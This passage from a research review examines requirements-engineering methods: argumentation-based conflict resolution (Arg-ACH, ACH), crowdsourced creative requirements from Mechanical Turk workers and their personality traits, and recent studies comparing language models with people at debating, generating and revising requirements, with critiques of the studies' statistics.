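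The more interesting result is that the Arg-ACH students agreed with one another more than the ACH students did. Seven of the ten Arg-ACH students put trains first, while the ACH students split evenly, five for trains and five for airports, so the groups' first choices differed by only two students. Murukannaiah and colleagues also compared the full rankings, using a distance that grows with the number of pairs of goals that two students ordered differently. The Arg-ACH rankings were closer together, but the p-value should be treated with some caution because it comes from a t-test, which assumes independent observations, and each student's ranking affects the distances for everyone else in the group.

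Even if the closer agreement is real, it doesn't show that the students chose well, because the problem had no right answer to check them against. The critical questions may have led more students to the same few entries in the database, which would produce agreement even if those entries didn't deserve so much weight.

### Does ACH reduce bias?

Arg-ACH takes its basic procedure from ACH, so it matters whether ACH works. US and British government handbooks recommend ACH to intelligence analysts, but few people had tested it when Arg-ACH appeared. In an early experiment with just 24 participants, Lehner and colleagues (2008) found that ACH reduced confirmation bias only among participants with no experience of analysis.

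Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, report a larger test with 50 British intelligence analysts. They randomly assigned half to be trained in ACH and use it, and let the other half work however they liked. The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man came from, given each tribe's share of the population and 12 clues with stated probabilities. Unlike the terrorism problem, this one had a correct answer, which was a tribe with a 46% chance of being his.

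In the ACH group, 36% of the analysts picked the right tribe, compared with 33% of the others, a difference that was not significant. The evidence on bias was mixed. ACH users paid more attention than the others to which clues could distinguish the tribes. But when they listed future signs to watch for, they were no more likely to name signs against their conclusion than signs supporting it. Only three of the 25 ACH users took the tribes' population shares into account, compared with 13 in the untrained group. Only five ACH users followed the method's central rule of relying solely on evidence against each hypothesis.

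They may have been right to disregard it. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, give an example with five pieces of evidence. Four strongly support hypothesis A and one strongly contradicts it. For hypothesis B, three are neutral, one mildly favourable and one mildly unfavourable. ACH ranks B higher because it ignores the support for A. In their analysis of probability judgments from the same 50 analysts, the untrained group was slightly more accurate than the ACH group.

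Arg-ACH avoids this problem because its averages include the arguments in favour. But Dhami and colleagues find it unclear how Arg-ACH would reduce confirmation bias or improve accuracy. A test on problems with known answers could settle this, at least for conflicts that depend on facts. The tribe problem is much tidier than most disputes over requirements, and 50 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit from ACH. Still, the evidence gives little reason to choose ACH as a foundation.

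### Choosing a winner or finding a compromise

Arg-ACH chooses one goal over the others. Murukannaiah and colleagues contrast this with older methods, which change the goals or have the stakeholders negotiate. Van Lamsweerde and colleagues transform goals until they no longer conflict. Antón and Potts look for obstacles and relax the goals they obstruct. In Robinson's negotiation method, stakeholders can exchange proposals and learn each other's motives. In the city example, any of these methods might lead to cheaper measures at both sites. Arg-ACH allows such a solution, because ACH has a step at which the analyst may combine, split or add goals, but its scores don't help the analyst find one.

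A second example, about a meeting scheduler, shows what this can miss. Stakeholders want to reduce users' effort and protect their privacy. Sharing a calendar with the scheduler saves effort but exposes private events, while entering availability every week protects privacy but takes more effort. The analyst then finds that an earlier app from the same company leaked users' schedules, and that most people in a poll didn't find weekly entry tiresome. Arg-ACH chooses privacy, with a belief score of 0.65 against 0.2 for reducing effort. But if the poll is right, users can protect their privacy with little effort, so the two goals barely conflict. Examining the beliefs was worthwhile because it showed this, and choosing one goal over the other added nothing useful.

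The method doesn't require the stakeholders to accept the result. An analyst at the city assigns the scores, and the hotel authority has no vote on its score of 0.15. This fits oddly with Singh's other work, which treats the parties as autonomous.

An earlier method suits that view better. In *Colaba*, Chopra and Singh (2011) describe a tool with which businesses argue about the protocol for dealing with each other. Anyone can propose a protocol, and the others either accept it or raise an issue. In their example, a seller of silicon wafers proposes a purchase protocol under the rules of a particular marketplace. The buyer objects that it provides for neither receipts nor refunds, and that the marketplace's policies are unfamiliar. She makes a counter-proposal, but the seller objects that it has no escrow, a neutral party to hold the money. The buyer offers to be the escrow herself. The seller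 rejects this because she would not be neutral, and makes another proposal. They eventually agree.

The tool stores these arguments so that later buyers and sellers can look up what others in their position objected to. Chopra and Singh acknowledge that the parties are not guaranteed to agree. The example is an illustration rather than a trial with real companies.

### Arguments between language models

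Researchers have recently begun to have language models argue about requirements. Oriol, Motger and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies to Enhance Requirements Engineering with Large Language Models*, found no earlier use of debate between models in requirements engineering. They tested it on sorting requirements into functional and non-functional ones, not on resolving conflicts. When two models argued opposite sides without replying to each other and a third judged, the F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, rose from 0.726 to 0.835. Letting the two reply to each other raised it only slightly further, to 0.841.

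*QUARE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does address conflicts. It assigns one model to each of five concerns, including safety and efficiency, and has the models criticise each other's requirements for up to three rounds. In an example about a self-driving car, the safety model's requirement allows 500 milliseconds for combining sensor data, so that the car can check it thoroughly, while the efficiency model's requirement allows only 30. Arg-ACH would have scored these two requirements and picked one. QUARE's process instead produces a fast path that takes at most 30 milliseconds and covers at least 99% of cases, a slower check of up to 500 milliseconds that runs separately when something looks wrong, and a fallback.

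In a follow-up, *ArgRE*, Cheng, Kim and colleagues (2026) add a formal rule for deciding which arguments to accept. The rule accepts an argument if nothing attacks it, or if accepted arguments defeat every argument that attacks it. In the car example, the final design defeats the intermediate proposal that had replaced the original 500-millisecond requirement. The original therefore becomes acceptable again, although nobody is still defending it, and a later stage has to merge it into the final design.

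Three raters scored how well the system justified 21 requirements, and gave it 4.32 out of 5, compared with 3.07 for a version without formal argumentation. The higher score is unsurprising, because the raters saw argument graphs for the system but only a list of requirements for the other version. They also agreed only weakly with each other. The requirements that survived the argument covered 84.7% of the applicable regulatory clauses, compared with 98.2% without argumentation, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Cheng and colleagues did not test whether the accepted requirements were right for the car, and they ran everything on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

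## Can the public supply creative requirements?

Protos takes stakeholders' needs as input, and Arg-ACH chooses between goals that somebody has already stated. Neither helps an engineer find out what people want. For a consumer product, where almost anybody might be a stakeholder, one option is to ask the public.

Crowd requirements engineering means gathering or processing requirements with the help of many members of the public. It includes paying people online to write or rate requirements. According to RE Magazine's *How Requirements Engineering can benefit from crowds*, it also includes mining the text and usage data that people produce anyway.

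In *Acquiring Creative Requirements from the Crowd*, Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and Singh (2016) look to the public for creative requirements. They use a widely accepted definition of creativity as novelty plus usefulness. A requirement is novel if a user finds it original and unexpected, and useful if it leads to products that users value. A requirement to switch off the lights in an empty room, for example, would be useful but hardly novel.

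### Passing ideas down a chain

Seeing other people's ideas can stimulate new ones, which is one reason to hold group discussions. But workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, live in different places and log in at different times, so Murukannaiah and colleagues passed ideas from one set of workers to the next.

The researchers paid 300 workers to write ideas for smart homes in three stages. The first 50 workers saw only sample material from the researchers. The next 128 each saw ten ideas from the first stage, and the last 122 each saw ten from the second. Every worker had to write at least ten ideas as user stories, a common format that gives a role, a feature and a benefit. In one example, a pet owner wants the house to report when the dog uses its door, so that she can keep track of the dog. After the researchers removed irrelevant and copied ideas,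 2,966 remained.

Another 300 workers rated the ideas from 1 to 5 for clarity, novelty and usefulness. The researchers discarded the ratings of ideas on which raters disagreed strongly, about 19% of the total. This made the scores more reliable, but it may have removed some of the most unusual ideas, since people are likely to disagree about those.

Before writing anything, each worker filled in two questionnaires. The first used 20 questions to measure the Big Five personality traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The second measured creative potential by asking workers how well 30 adjectives described them. "Unconventional" and "snobbish" raise the score, while "conservative" and "honest" lower it.

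The researchers used these scores to decide whose ideas each later worker would see. They had six rules:

| Rule | Whose ideas the worker saw | Novelty, stage 2 | Novelty, stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar personality | The three earlier workers most like them | 3.22 | 3.07 |
| Dissimilar personality | The three least like them | 2.98 | 3.06 |
| Mixed personality | The two most like them and the two least like them | 3.51 | 3.42 |
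| Higher creative potential | Three from the third of earlier workers above their own | 3.92 | 3.57 |
| Similar creative potential | Three from the same third | 3.20 | 3.41 |
| Lower creative potential | Three from the third below | 3.06 | 3.09 |

The 3.92 is probably a misprint, because it doesn't fit the reported average of 3.21 for all of stage 2. A figure of about 3.4 would fit.

### Who had the creative ideas?

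Murukannaiah and colleagues used regression to estimate how each trait relates to the ratings when the other traits stay the same. The coefficients below appear to be the change in an idea's rating for each extra point on the trait's five-point scale:

| Trait of the worker | Novelty | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Creative potential | +0.174 (p = 0.03) | Not significant |
| Openness | +0.099 (p = 0.04) | Not significant |
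| Conscientiousness | +0.064 (p = 0.04) | +0.151 (p = 0.01) |
| Agreeableness | Not significant | +0.163 (p = 0.01) |
| Extraversion | Not significant | −0.097 (p = 0.03) |
| Neuroticism | Not significant | Not significant |

Earlier studies usually linked extraversion with more creativity. Murukannaiah and colleagues suggest that introverts did better here because crowd workers work alone.

All of these effects are too small for any company to use the questionnaires to pick out its most creative customers. Together the traits explain 1.2% of the variance in novelty and 2.0% of the variance in usefulness. Creative potential has the largest coefficient for novelty, but the workers' scores on it varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.36. A worker one standard deviation above the average would therefore write ideas rated about 0.06 points more novel.

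Murukannaiah and colleagues accept that the traits predict poorly but argue that the relationships can still be real, which is correct in principle. However, they treated each idea as a separate observation, even though each worker wrote about ten ideas, all with the same personality scores. The analysis therefore treats 300 people as if they were nearly 3,000. How much this matters depends on how similar the ratings of one worker's ideas are. If they correlate at just 0.1, the standard errors should be about 38% larger. A p-value of 0.03 then becomes about 0.12, and one of 0.01 becomes about 0.06, so none of the six significant results would clearly remain significant. The data are public, so anyone could rerun the analysis with each worker's ideas grouped together.

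### Did seeing other people's ideas help?

Among the personality rules, the mixed rule produced the most novel ideas in both stages (p = 0.02 and p = 0.04). Among the rules based on creative potential, showing people the ideas of more creative workers produced the most novel ideas in both stages, but the differences were significant only in stage 3 (p = 0.03). No rule significantly affected usefulness.

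Across the whole chain, average novelty rose from 3.05 in the first stage to 3.21 and then 3.26, but the increase was not significant (p = 0.13). When Murukannaiah and colleagues included only the later workers working under the two winning rules, novelty rose from 3.05 to 3.45 and then 3.49, a significant increase (p = 0.01). They conclude that a chain can work if someone selects the earlier ideas carefully.

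Picking the winning rules after seeing the results exaggerates how well they work, because some groups will come out ahead by luck. This turns out to be a smaller problem than it sounds. The same two rules came first in both stages, and the stages had different workers. Somebody who had chosen the winners from stage 2 alone would still have found an average of 3.49 in stage 3, well above the starting point. (The p-values are again too optimistic, since each rule applied to only about 20 workers per stage.)

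Pay is harder to rule out as an explanation. Workers earned $3, plus 20 cents for each idea that the researchers judged more creative than the ones shown, up to another dollar. First-stage workers had little to beat, but later workers had to beat ten other people's ideas without repeating any of them. Later workers' ideas may have been more novel because the obvious ones were already taken and the bonus was harder to earn, even if nothing they read inspired them. Murukannaiah and colleagues themselves use the bonus to explain why showing people the ideas of less creative workers did badly.

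The study also had no group that saw ten ideas picked at random from everyone in the previous stage, so it can't show whether matching personalities works better than random selection. The mixed rule drew on four earlier workers, while the other two personality rules drew on three, so its workers may simply have seen a wider range of ideas.

### Working alone or in teams

In their follow-up, *Enhancing Creativity as Innovation via Asynchronous Crowdwork*, Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and Singh (2022) recruited 323 workers on the same website. They set a narrower task, which was to suggest detailed scenarios for smart lighting, such as outdoor lights that scare off intruders. In the main comparison, 95 people worked alone and 108 worked in teams of four, which the researchers filled as people arrived. Team members could read and comment on each other's scenarios, and had to wait at least three hours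 before submitting their work. Two raters, who didn't know which scenarios came from teams, scored a random sample using written criteria.

Teams and solo workers did not differ significantly in novelty (p = 0.14) or usefulness (p = 0.78). Murukannaiah and colleagues then compared team members by when they had joined. Those who joined last, and so could read their teammates' scenarios from the start, wrote more novel scenarios than solo workers did (p = 0.03), but not significantly more novel ones than those who joined first (p = 0.14).

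The overall comparison doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that teamwork produces more creative ideas than solo work. The result for last joiners concerns only novelty, which is half of the paper's definition of creativity, but it fits the idea behind the 2016 chain. Team members hardly talked to each other, with a median of one comment, question or answer, so any benefit to the last joiners probably came from reading.

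The results on personality were less consistent with the earlier study, from 2016, in which a mix of personalities had worked best. This time the researchers used the DISC test, which sorts people into four types, two of them "active" and two "reflective". Personality made no significant difference among solo workers. To test its effect in teams, the researchers put the remaining 120 workers into ten active, ten reflective and ten mixed teams. Reflective teams wrote more novel scenarios than active teams (p = 0.02), and mixed teams came in between.

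The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because the 2016 mix concerned whose ideas a person read, and the two tests measure different things. But someone setting up a crowd project would get different advice from each. Personality also had no effect on usefulness in 2022, but had seemed to matter in 2016. Ten teams of each kind are a small sample, and Murukannaiah and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how reliable the free online version of the DISC test is.

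Solo workers wrote more scenarios than team members (p = 0.03) and reported spending about the same time on them. Team members enjoyed the work more, felt more confident about their scenarios and were less anxious, though all these differences were small. Despite their greater confidence, their scenarios were not measurably better. Murukannaiah and colleagues cite earlier research in which most people thought more highly of their own ideas when they worked in a group.

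In both studies, the researchers found no way of organising the work that made ideas more useful. In 2016, at least, there was little room for improvement, because more than 60% of the usefulness scores were already high or very high.

### Reusing the ideas, and other things people write

In *Toward Automating Crowd RE*, Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and Singh (2017) describe the public dataset of smart-home ideas, which contains the 2,966 requirements, 8,115 ratings and the workers' questionnaire scores. They hoped others would use it to build software that groups similar requirements, finds conflicts and predicts novelty. The paper also shows that some ideas received fewer ratings than the 2016 account suggests. At least three people were supposed to rate each idea, but 28% of the ideas had only one or two raters and about 3% had none.

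Other researchers have used or cited the dataset. *Topic Modeling on User Stories using Word Mover's Distance* (2020) uses it to test a way of finding common themes in user stories, and *ReqSeek* (2026), on identifying requirements automatically, still cites it.

Singh has also worked on finding requirements in text that people wrote for other reasons. *Caspar* (Guo and Singh, 2020) treats a negative app review as a short story in which the user does something and the app then misbehaves, and presents software that extracts these pairs of events. Measured against human readers, the software had a precision of 92.9% and a recall of 34.2%, so nearly all the pairs it extracted were right but it missed about two-thirds of them. Missing that many is acceptable when hundreds of people complain about the same fault, but less so when only one person has noticed it. In *Saga* (2025), Guo and Singh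 move from pairs of events to the structure of whole stories.

Data breach reports are another source. *Çorba* (2019), by Guo, Kafalı and colleagues, uses crowd workers to obtain requirements from regulations and breach reports. A related poster, *Toward extraction of security requirements from text*, combines crowd workers with automated extraction to improve security and privacy requirements. Breach reports cover failures that designers may not have thought to ask about because they appeared only after people had started using the system. Reviews and breach reports are better suited to finding useful requirements than novel ones, because they mostly concern things that have already gone wrong.

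Language models can now do some of this work. In *From Reviews to Requirements* (2026), models turned app reviews into user stories, and an automated scorer compared these with stories by human experts. The models did better at keeping each story to a single feature (about 0.82 against 0.76), while the experts did slightly better on uniqueness (0.33 against 0.29 to 0.31). *User Reviews as a Source for Usability Requirements* (2026) found that a model labeling reviews agreed with human raters too little to replace them.

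### Can language models have the ideas instead?

In 2016 Murukannaiah and colleagues argued for relying on people because creative intelligence "remains out of the reach of the artificial". That is no longer true, at least by their own definition of creativity.

Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*. They asked 140 people and seven language models to invent features for everyday products such as backpacks and refrigerators. A model then rewrote every idea as a short product description so that nobody could judge by writing style. Online raters scored the ideas from 1 to 5 for originality, usefulness and other qualities, much as in the 2016 study.

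On average, raters found the models' ideas more original and more useful, but the people's ideas more feasible. When the task was to meet an unmet user need, which is close to requirements engineering, people's ideas averaged 2.57 for originality, and every model scored higher. People improved to 2.93 when they had to borrow a property from something unrelated, such as a cactus. The two best models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, scored 3.83 and 3.76 on that task, and both are now old models.

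On the borrowing task, the most original tenth of the people's ideas were as original as the models' best, but much less useful. One person, inspired by a pickle, proposed a green desk that smells of vinegar and releases juice when squeezed. The idea scored 4.78 for originality and 1.22 for usefulness.

People may still produce more varied requirements than language models. In *Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?*, Quattrocchi, Pasquale and colleagues (2025) repeated an experiment in which 30 students had interviewed a fictitious customer about software for a summer camp, replacing the students with 30 copies of each of ten models. The best models covered 96% of the customer's 53 original user stories, while the students covered 53%. But the students' sets of stories overlapped very little and scored 98.6% for diversity, compared with 44% to 75% for copies of the same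 model.

Both measures depend on the same automatic test of whether two stories are similar. If students use unusual wording, their coverage falls and their diversity rises, even if their ideas are ordinary. The models also interviewed another model that had been given the 53 stories, and that model may have passed on their wording. So the gap in variety is probably real but smaller than it looks. Quattrocchi and colleagues also conclude that the models are less creative, but the diversity score doesn't measure whether anyone would find a story novel.

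In *Analysis of LLMs vs Human Experts in Requirements Engineering* (2025), Hymel and Johnson, who work for the software company Crowdbotics, asked 50 people to describe software they wanted. GPT-4 wrote requirements from a single prompt, and a freelance expert had an hour to write their own. On a ten-point scale, the people rated GPT-4's version 1.12 points higher than the expert's for how well it matched their idea, though the experts were not allowed to ask them questions.

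A small experiment suggests that human discussion can improve the requirements a language model writes. In *Collaborative and AI-Supported Requirements Elicitation*, Salgado Neto, Araujo and de Souza Santos (2026) compared three requirements documents for a room-booking system. The one written by three people scored 2.5 for overall quality, and the one written by a language model scored 3.5. A third, which a model wrote from a transcript of the three people's discussion, scored 4.0. With only one document of each kind and two raters, the half-point difference between the model-written documents could easily be due to chance.

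A model can also help people express what they already want. In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026), users of programming tools wrote requirements, GPT-4o revised them, and the same users judged the result. The survey *Adapt the Object to the Subject* (2026) reports that such revisions made requirements clearer and closer to what the stakeholders meant.

This seems a better division of labour than the one Murukannaiah and colleagues had in mind, in which people supply the creative ideas and software sorts them. A model can propose a feature, but the proposal becomes a requirement only if some stakeholder wants it. In 2017 they conjectured that useful requirements are likely to be the ones many users propose. That makes sense when the proposals come from different people, because each one is evidence that another person wants the feature. If thirty copies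 of a model propose the same feature, the designer still doesn't know whether anybody wants it.
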